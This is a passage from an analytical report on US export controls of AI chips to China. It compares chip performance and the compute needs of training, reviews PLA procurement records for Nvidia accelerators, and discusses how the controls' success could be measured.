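They also calculated how large a gap perfectly effective controls would create by comparing the B300 with the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. The gap was 23.6 times when that chip was the H20. It fell to 3.54 times once Nvidia was allowed to sell the H200.

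Both gaps depend on the number format. The TPP formula uses a chip's highest score in any format, and the B300 scores highest on 4-bit numbers, with 14,000 trillion operations a second:

14,000 × 4 = 56,000

This is 3.54 times the H200's score of about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H200 and 15 times as fast as an H20. The published gaps therefore overstate the difference between the chips for work that needs longer numbers. They are also gaps between single chips, so they don't measure how much compute either country has.

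In October 2022, American officials expected export controls to leave Chinese customers with the V100, according to government sources who spoke to CSIS. They thought Nvidia would need years to design a legal alternative. They did not know that the company could slow the links between finished A100s by blowing fuses in the chips, which let it offer China a new product, the A800, almost at once.

### How many old chips replace a new one

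The number of chips that a training run needs is roughly

chips needed = total operations / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × time)

Take a run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, that has to finish in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. With A100s, it needs

3.3 × 10^24 / (312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000) ≈ 10,200 chips

| Chip | Number needed | Power of the chips alone |
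| --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 25,500 | 7.6 megawatts |
| H20 | 21,500 | 8.6 megawatts |
| A100 | 10,200 | 4.1 megawatts |
| H100 or H200 | 3,200 | 2.3 megawatts |
| B300 | 1,400 | 1.6 megawatts |

The same run would take about 5,800 Ascend 950DTs or 800 Rubins. A company can also use fewer chips for longer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Over 30 days, the A100s would use about 1,300 megawatt-hours more than the H100s, which would cost about $105,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even if cooling doubled that, it would be trivial next to the price of thousands of accelerators.

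### Communication, failures and memory

The formula assumes utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows, but utilisation usually falls. In the simplest way of dividing the work, every chip trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data. After each step, the chips average their corrections so the copies stay identical. Three A100s sharing one H100's work finish the arithmetic in about the same time. But each A100 sends and receives about as many corrections as the H100 did, over links that are a third slower, so it spends more of its time waiting. If this cuts utilisation from 40 to 30 percent, the run needs 13,600 A100s instead of 10,200.

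Chips exchange data more slowly when they are in different racks. Each chip in a 72-chip Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others but only 100 to chips outside it, according to Epoch AI. With fewer, faster chips, more of the traffic can stay inside the rack.

Huawei responds by building much larger groups of chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips at 400 gigabytes a second each, and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192. In the larger system, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

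The SuperPoD also takes up a lot of space. Its 160 cabinets have about the same 4-bit speed as five Nvidia racks, according to Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*. Huawei plans to join 64 of these systems into one cluster, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* called a "brute force" approach. A full cluster would have about 524,000 chips, more than the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

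A cluster with more chips also breaks down more often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 3,200 chips would stop about 1.5 times a day and one of 10,200 nearly five times. If restarting and repeating lost work takes half an hour each time, the smaller cluster loses 3 percent of its time and the larger one 10 percent. Chips that have already run hot for several years may fail more often.

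Memory sets a minimum number of chips for training a model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter, its correction and the records that guide later corrections. A model with 671 billion parameters therefore needs about 10,700 gigabytes, enough to fill 134 A100s or 336 V100s before any training data was loaded. A cluster of 10,200 A100s has plenty of memory, but each copy of the model has to be spread over many chips, which adds to the traffic between them.

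### Why the H20 is better at inference than its speed suggests

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 37 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores each in one byte. For a single conversation, the limit is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model

For a single user, an A100 could generate about 55 tokens a second, an H100 about 90 and an H20 about 108. The H20 would therefore respond faster than the H100, even though it has 15 percent of the H100's computing speed.

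The H100 regains its lead when many people use the model. A chip can read the parameters once and apply them to many conversations, until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On 8-bit numbers an H20 reaches that point at about 37 conversations and an H100 at nearly 300. At full load the H100 writes almost seven times as many tokens in total. (This ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, which would lower both numbers.)

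A chip can process many tokens of a prompt together, so reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing an answer. Huawei sells the Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory that is easier to obtain, for reading prompts, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers. A data centre with chips of several ages can divide its work the same way.

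Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably still gives the B300 an advantage in practice.

### How Tencent trained a large model on H20s

In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, one of the best open models of its time, and said it had trained the model on H20s. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the published code to see how, and concluded that better software was making American limits on hardware futile.

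Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many smaller networks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model has 389 billion parameters but uses only 52 billion for any one token, so it needs about an eighth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model that large would probably perform better. All 389 billion parameters also have to stay in memory, which suits the H20, a slow chip with a lot of memory.

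Tencent also used shorter numbers. The bfloat16 format has half the bits of an ordinary 32-bit number and covers the same range with fewer digits. Combining the two formats can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100, according to Gupta and colleagues. Even shorter numbers work once a model is trained. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which shortening a small Llama model's numbers from 16 to 8 bits changed its prediction score by only about 0.02 percent.

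But shorter numbers often help new chips more than old ones. The V100 has no circuits for bfloat16, the A100 has none for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the H100 has none for 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA says Rubin does 35,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit training. An A100 that has to train in 16 bits does 312 trillion, so one Rubin could replace 112 A100s instead of thirteen, if the model learns equally well from 4-bit numbers. Numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits, so there is little left to gain from shortening them further.

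Tencent used DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library, to split the model across many chips so that it would fit into memory. Each chip stores a slice of the parameters, corrections and training records, and fetches other slices when it needs them. Tencent sped up these transfers by letting the chips read each other's memory directly, without going through the server's main processor. Nvidia's drivers allow this only on data-centre chips, but in June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released modified drivers that let RTX 4090 gaming cards exchange data directly within a server. People in China were already using such cards for AI.

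### Does an H20 have three-quarters of an H100's performance?

On published specifications, the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed, and the gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated imply the same share (3.54 / 23.6 = 0.15). *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which is too high for training by a factor of about five. That figure comes from a news headline about "28% lower performance". *Whack-a-Chip* is right that the H20 has more memory than the H100.

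The error matters because it makes the hardware handicap look small enough for clever software to overcome. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × 52 × 10^9 × 7 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Doing that in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation would take about 14,200 H20s or 2,100 H100s. At the price Chinese customers paid for them, the H20s would have cost about $170 million, compared with about $60 million for the H100s. Tencent could afford the difference, and its software helped it use the chips well. But it also had to buy nearly seven times as many chips, which a company can do only while the weaker chip is on sale.

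It is also not certain that Tencent used only H20s. The code shows that Tencent trained on fairly modern Nvidia data-centre chips, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so they relied on Tencent's own description of the chips. That description is probably accurate, since the company openly named A100s when describing another AI model that year.

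### Does better software cancel out the controls?

CSIS gave the main reply to this kind of argument after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. DeepSeek had published nearly all its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Suppose American companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a new method halves the compute every model needs. Both sides can then do twice as much, and the ratio is still ten to one.

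This reply is convincing for a race to build the best model, but it doesn't apply to a task of fixed size. If new software cuts the number of A100s a PLA translation system needs from forty to twenty, the PLA saves twenty chips whether or not the Americans save some too. Some methods also help one side more than the other. Workarounds for slow links are most useful to those who have them, and 4-bit training is most useful to owners of the newest chips.

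A single efficient training run can be misleading evidence of how many chips a developer needs. DeepSeek clearly stated that the $5.6 million cost of training V3 covered only the final run, yet people often cite it as proof that large numbers of chips are unnecessary. DeepSeek's parent company had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. SemiAnalysis later estimated, from anonymous sources, that the two companies had another 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 30,000 H20s.

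After DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, it had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. A shortage would fit Heim's view that a lack of chips hurts deployment before it hurts training.

### What Chinese companies trained on in 2026

Chinese companies have moved inference to Huawei's chips faster than they have moved training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers there to help, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

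In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually takes much less compute than that earlier stage, pre-training. The team adjusted all the parameters, which would take about 26,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. The chips had about 128,000 gigabytes in total. The project seriously tested splitting a model across Ascends, but it didn't test keeping tens of thousands of them working together for months. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

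凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) listed three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, Ernie 5.0, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and noted that as of September none of their makers had advertised training them on Chinese chips. This doesn't prove that they used Nvidia chips, but a company that had trained a model that large on Ascend chips would have had every reason to publicise it. The article did mention reports of Chinese chips being used to train models with around a trillion parameters.

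Software for the Ascends has improved since then. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its basic programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) described Huawei's software as already mature and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still put the software years behind Nvidia's. The two assessments conflict less over inference, where DeepSeek now uses Ascends to serve real customers. In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

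A harder test should come in 2027. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to industry sources cited in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large V5 will be. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) roughly estimated that a company would need 30,000 H100s or 30,000 Ascend 950s. The Ascend figure looks too low, since the chip has about half the H100's speed. A better guess is 60,000, or nearly a fifth of the 950DTs that Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

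## What do the Chinese military's own purchase records show?

PLA units have kept requesting Nvidia chips even as Beijing presses them to buy Huawei's. The units publish many of their requests and contracts online, and hundreds of these documents since 2019 name American accelerators. Most of the known orders are small, and the documents rarely show whether the chips arrived. They are good evidence that parts of the Chinese military wanted American chips, but much weaker evidence that the military depended on them.

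### What the PLA bought when it could buy freely

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined about 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020, before the controls on advanced chips. It found 24 contracts for AI chips, for a total of 97 chips. The total includes FPGAs and custom processors as well as Nvidia's graphics processors.

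American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei and Phytium, so the PLA seems to have preferred American ones when it could choose freely. None of the seven Chinese vendors was on an American blacklist, and probably none of the sales needed a licence from any government. These purchases therefore aren't evidence that the PLA got round the controls.

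### What it has asked for since

To study the PLA's AI projects, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, and then read a large subset themselves. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapon. Some units wanted chips designed by Nvidia or AMD, but the researchers left counting those requests to later work. They did not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check their interpretation.

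A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA announced in the same two years. The 2,090 contracts with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly a tenth of a percent of China's military spending over the period. At $30,000 a chip, it would buy fewer than 18,000 H100s, and the contracts also covered things like vehicles, software and data.

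WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, has published the largest count of requests for particular chips. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name an accelerator by model, and nearly half of those name the A100 or the A800, a version of the A100 made for China.

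| Chip | Records that name it | When Nvidia could sell it to ordinary Chinese companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 177 | 2020 to 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Never |
| H800 | 17 | 2023, until October |

The A100 figure covers the whole period, including two years when most Chinese companies could buy the chip legally, so these totals are not a count of violations. The 58 records for the H100 are better evidence of demand for banned chips, because Nvidia never had general permission to sell that chip in China.

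Nearly every branch of the PLA appears in the records. The largest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and electronic spying, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Other units worked on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions. The orders were often small. The Cyberspace Force unit that wanted A100s to crack passwords asked for four servers, and another unit included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for a building.

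The largest contract was an exception. NUDT, the military university that builds supercomputers, awarded a Chinese distributor 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers. That is about 835,000 yuan per server, a plausible price for one with eight A100s. If every server had eight, the cluster would have about 3,800 accelerators and could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in around 80 days. The cluster would be much less powerful if the servers had fewer or weaker chips.

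The controls made buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, failed to complete some purchases of American chips after the 2022 and 2023 rules and had to advertise them again in another form. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) found that the PLA faced friction and shortages but kept buying. Costello told the Times that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by accepting lower specifications and partly by using new kinds of suppliers.

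### Sixteen H100s and some old V100s

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to model how objects reflect radar and give off heat, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Such modelling can help a missile recognise its target or help designers hide an aircraft. The laboratory planned to use a DeepSeek language model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba one with 32 billion.

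The size of the order hints at what the laboratory meant to do. Retraining all of the larger model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or

70 × 10^9 × 16 = 1,120 gigabytes

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is just enough to retrain the model and far more than it takes to run it, so the laboratory probably wanted to adapt the model to its own data. Nine of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would also have had enough memory. The model is probably one that DeepSeek built on Llama, an open model from Meta, so this Chinese military project may have started from a largely American model.

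A July 2024 request shows that some units are content with much older chips. A PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that tops the world ranking, has nearly 14 million cores and could supply those core-hours in only about 44 minutes.

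A third request, from July 2025, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could include modelling weapons, but the phrase is too vague to confirm that. They report seeing hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. WireScreen drew on the same kind of public notices, so its 540 records must overlap with theirs, and the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

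### A military-linked university buys H200s

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the university bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The licensing policy that has let some Chinese companies buy H200s since January excludes the university. But the purchase record does not show where the cards came from or whether the supplier delivered them, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) pointed out.

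The buyer was the university's management school, so these two cards probably have little to do with missiles. In April one of the university's institutes paid 375,000 yuan to run simulations of structures and fluid flow on at least 24 A100s. In January its cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each, for seven months, to fine-tune AI models and train them by trial and error. Washington began allowing licensed sales of H200s to China only that month, so the chips in those servers had probably reached China some other way or were in another country.

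The prices show how differently the controls affect buying and renting. Each H200 cost the university about $61,500, at least twice the usual price. Each rented server cost about 441,000 yuan for seven months, which works out at

441,000 / (8 chips × 5,090 hours) ≈ 11 yuan per chip-hour

or about $1.50. At that rate, the university could rent an H200 day and night for four and a half years before spending what it paid to buy one. Another Chinese university got H800s for 10 yuan an hour. Rents this low are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, at least for small customers. A company that trains large models needs thousands of chips in one place, and spare servers scattered around the country are of little use to it.

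Baptista's review of 26 records from 2026 found similar purchases elsewhere, including four A800s for Beihang University, which has close ties to military aviation. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), calls this an underestimate because the count covers about six months and includes only chips that the documents name.

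Some of the military links in that count are weak. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, and had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS flagged it because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence company. By that standard, most large Chinese technical universities would count as military-linked, so finding a chip at one of them is weak evidence that the PLA has it.

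### Using models that civilians trained

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without buying any, by using AI models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as a separate route. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek in a control system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack".

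More recent requests cover a wider range of models. In November 2026, two US House committees reported on PLA notices that named DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January the PLA sought servers for a command system that would work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it wanted four families of models to run on a military network with no internet connection. It also wanted a model to help write medical records, an example of the office work that makes up much of these requests.

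The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. One of their examples suggests slow progress. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range where DeepSeek would provide "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A July 2026 notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek used the same two phrases. The PLA may still have been looking for a working version sixteen months later, or a different unit may have copied the wording.

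Export controls can hardly stop the PLA from using these models once they exist, because a military unit can download and run them on its own machines. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single server with eight Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek didn't need smuggled chips to make the model. It trained V3 and R1 largely on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could sell freely in China at the time, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP.

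The controls can still slow the companies that make the next models, however many chips the PLA itself obtains. But the PLA will always have access to at least the best model that anyone in the world publishes. If DeepSeek fell two years behind, a PLA unit could download an American open model, as the laboratory with the sixteen H100s may in effect have done.

### From a request to a working chip

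To buy chips, a unit publishes a request, a supplier wins the contract and delivers them, and the unit puts them to use. The studies document the early stages of this process fairly well but hardly cover the later ones.

| Study | Documents | Stage | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | 66,000 records, 2020 | Contracts | 97 AI chips, probably all legal |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests, 2023–24 | Requests | American chips and models trained on them, not counted |
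| WireScreen | Over 3,800 records, 2019–25 | Requests and contracts | Over 540 that name an accelerator |
| C4ADS | Contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly contracts | At least 56 restricted chips |
| Baptista | 26 records, 2026 | Mostly contracts | Restricted chips bought and rented |

The records contain agreements to deliver chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that they do not indicate whether controlled items reached the military, and the Jiangnan Institute's attempted purchases failed. WireScreen's title, which claims that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, therefore goes further than the evidence. So does Costello's statement to the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military.

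Still, the PLA probably received much of what it ordered, though late and at a high price. Chinese public bodies must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista, although the military buys under its own regulations. Units also kept placing such orders for years, which they would probably not have done if nothing had ever arrived.

Secret purchases are a bigger gap in the records. No study includes classified documents, and a unit that wants chips for its most sensitive work has strong reasons not to publish a request. The PLA publishes many requests to attract companies that don't usually work for the military. The records therefore overrepresent routine purchases and experiments, and the PLA's total purchases could be many times the public total. For example, the PLA could have a large secret computing cluster that doesn't appear in the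 records, although its electricity use would be hard to hide from satellites.

Requesting a particular chip also doesn't prove that no other chip would work. Engineers tend to specify what they know, and most AI software is easiest to run on Nvidia's chips. The price that Northwestern Polytechnical accepted is better evidence, because it indicates how much the university valued Nvidia's chips. Each H200 cost about three times as much as Epoch AI's guess at the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but is only 1.8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Either the university could not get the Huawei chip, or it thought Nvidia's software and memory were worth a premium of about 70 percent for the same computing speed.

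### Does the PLA need or trust American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. McFaul and Bresnick quote him and cite the sixteen H100s they found in the PLA's purchase records as evidence against his claim.

The records contradict Huang on what PLA units are willing to use. Beijing distrusts American chips, and many requests in McFaul and Bresnick's data require domestic technology. But a hidden flaw matters much less in a password-cracking server on a closed network than in a missile, and a unit with a deadline may prefer the chip that works. The Times also raised the possibility that some units wanted Nvidia's chips to study their weaknesses or copy them.

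Huang's claim may be becoming more accurate. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. He found that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm that trend, according to Taipei Times (2025), but its own search found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. CSET had found no such orders in 2020. The shift to Chinese hardware may be smaller than it appears, because WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands.

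Defending Huang's position, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested, which suggests that the PLA relies on domestic chips. He is right that nobody trains a frontier model on sixteen H100s. But PLA units described adapting a model, running one on a closed network and cracking passwords, all of which can be done with a few servers.

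The company also spoke of "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", which is almost certainly too low. If WireScreen's 540 records averaged only four chips each, and suppliers filled only one order in ten, the PLA would have received more than 200. DroneXL (2025) reported Rizzo's earlier argument that restricted chips were useless to a military without support, software or maintenance. That is a fair point about old chips that a unit owns, but it doesn't apply to rented ones, because the company that rents out the server keeps it running.

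AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in November 2026 that China was "seeking to evade" the controls to get the chips behind its military AI programme. That conclusion and Huang's claim about need can both be true, because the PLA can want the best chips and still manage without them, though somewhat more slowly and less conveniently.

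### The small-buyer problem

Suppose the PLA wants 10,000 H100s, many times what the public requests add up to, if NUDT's large cluster is left out. Chinese companies already own nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, so the PLA would need about half a percent of them. If the controls removed half of the national supply, it would need about 1 percent. To leave the PLA short by scarcity alone, when it gets first pick, the controls would have to remove

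1 − 10,000 / 1,900,000 ≈ 99.5 percent

of the chips in the country. No export control has come close to that for a product that sells by the million.

High prices don't slow the military much either. At the $61,500 per chip that Northwestern Polytechnical paid, 10,000 H200s would cost $615 million, about twice the normal price. The extra $300 million or so is about a tenth of a percent of China's annual military spending.

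Stopping the suppliers is difficult because a small buyer can try many of them. If 90 percent of attempts to buy a restricted server fail, a unit that tries 20 independent suppliers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9^20). WireScreen counted 374 suppliers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one of the PLA's AI contracts, and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of these private firms were not under American sanctions.

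The US government can add suppliers to the Entity List, but usually does so late. In 2022, the Tianjin company Sitonholy, then an official Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The Commerce Department didn't sanction it until 2024, by which time CSET had already compared such crackdowns to "whack-a-mole".

Renting makes the buyer even harder to find. The PLA's logistics force signed a framework contract worth 20 million yuan with a Chinese computing company. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for about 230 accelerators running continuously for a year. The chips would stay in a commercial data centre and the PLA would only send in jobs, so customs officers would have no shipment to intercept. The new American rule on remote access mainly concerns data centres outside China and doesn't address chips already in the country.

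A large buyer has none of these advantages. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses at least 70 megawatts and costs billions of dollars, and few suppliers could fill the order without attracting attention. The controls are therefore much more effective against a company that wants to train a frontier model than against a military unit that wants two servers.

The Jiangnan Institute had to advertise for the same chips again, which contradicts this argument's assumption that the PLA gets first pick. In peacetime, PLA units seem to buy chips much as other customers do, with small budgets and unreliable suppliers, and the controls can delay them for months. In a war, when delays would matter more, the controls may hinder the PLA less because the government could requisition civilian data centres.

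### Limit the whole country, or give up?

Many people accept the small-buyer problem but draw opposite conclusions from it. Those who favour country-wide limits reason that nobody can keep chips from the PLA once they are in China, so the chips must not get there. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, takes this argument furthest. It argues that selling China advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, amounts to helping its armed forces.

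CSET took a more moderate position in 2022. It said controls on particular users were not enough and proposed rules based on what a chip can do, regardless of who buys it. It warned that a full chip embargo would alienate partners in Asia and endanger the American chip industry. The October 2022 rule took much the same approach by setting a performance threshold for everyone in China.

Others conclude that the controls are futile as a military measure. If the PLA needs a few thousand chips and China has well over a million, a stricter rule would reduce American companies' sales without hindering the PLA. Nvidia's statements imply the same view, although the company has billions of dollars at stake.

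The critics have the better argument about the PLA's own purchases. Even a strict country-wide limit would leave enough chips for every military purchase in the public records. AsiaOne cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using Nvidia's restricted chips. That is over fifty times the value of the largest military contract WireScreen found.

Country-wide limits can still affect the PLA through the civilian AI models it uses. A chip shortage that is harmless to a military unit with two servers can be serious for DeepSeek, whose models the PLA eventually uses. Controls on named military users can't have this effect, because DeepSeek and Alibaba need the chips for civilian work. The military case for country-wide limits therefore rests mainly on slowing civilian companies, even when its defenders cite a PLA request for sixteen H100s.

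The argument would also change if the PLA came to need far more chips. For example, it would no longer be a small buyer if it gave a million officers and analysts AI assistants that need a lot of computing power. The public records show no sign of such demand yet, but they come mostly from years when the PLA was still experimenting, and armed forces usually order more of a tool once they find it useful.

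## If weapons can use older chips, what should be controlled, and how would success be measured?

Chip controls are a poor way to keep China from building missiles and radars, because it already makes the mature-node chips they use. The controls are better at limiting China's total AI compute, as long as they cover chipmaking tools and large numbers of older accelerators as well as the newest chips. How much limiting compute weakens the PLA is still unknown. The US government doesn't seem to have published an attempt to measure it, and few weapons designed under the controls will enter service before 2032.

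### Four ways to measure success

A control is effective to the extent that it changes what would have happened without it:

effect = outcome with the control − outcome without it

Analysts can observe only the first of these outcomes. Comparing China before and after 2022 doesn't help, because its stock of accelerators kept growing, so the controls would appear to have increased it. Analysts have to guess the second outcome, and their conclusions depend heavily on that guess. For example, the estimate that the controls left China with about half the AI compute it would otherwise have had depends on what share of the world's chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

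People also disagree about which outcome to measure. The process node that Chinese factories have reached is the easiest to check, since anyone can buy a phone and examine its processor. After Huawei released its 7 nm phone chip in 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called its success "disturbing", according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, said SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the same machines. Three years later, SMIC's newest process is still 7 nm-class, so the controls on tools look successful by this measure. But the node doesn't show how many chips a factory makes, or whether the PLA needs them.

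National compute is closer to what the 2022 rule was meant to limit, and it includes old accelerators as well as new ones. But the data on it are poor. The high estimate is more than five times the low one for smuggled chips, and thirteen times for rented chips.

The quality of Chinese AI models matters more directly to the PLA, which uses them. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). They gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice, while the best closed American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest American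 models.

On general tests, the best open models trail by only a few months, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. And a model might be worse because its makers had poorer data or less experience, not just fewer chips.

The controls ultimately aim to limit China's fielded military capability, which is the slowest outcome to change. For example, if a weapon enters service ten years after its designers finalize the electronics, and they chose processors that had already been on sale for five years, the weapon will enter service with processors first sold 15 years earlier.

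| Year | What happens | What an evaluator would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Washington restricts accelerators. One missile team fixes its electronics. | Nothing yet |
| 2025 | Chinese companies own half the compute they would have owned. | Success on national compute |
| 2027 | A second team chooses among processors from 2022. | Perhaps weaker AI models, but no change in weapons |
| 2032 | The first missile enters service. | No change in weapons |
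| 2037 | The second missile enters service. | Still no change in weapons |

An export control could halve China's compute within three years without affecting its missiles for fifteen. Drones and planning software change much faster than missiles, though, and a chip designer that loses its foundry, as Phytium did, is affected immediately.

The delay also makes a useless control easy to defend, because its supporters can always say the effect is still to come. It would be fairer to decide in advance which earlier signs to track, such as the processors in Chinese arms makers' newest prototypes or the number of accelerators PLA units have running.

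### What GAO and BIS have measured

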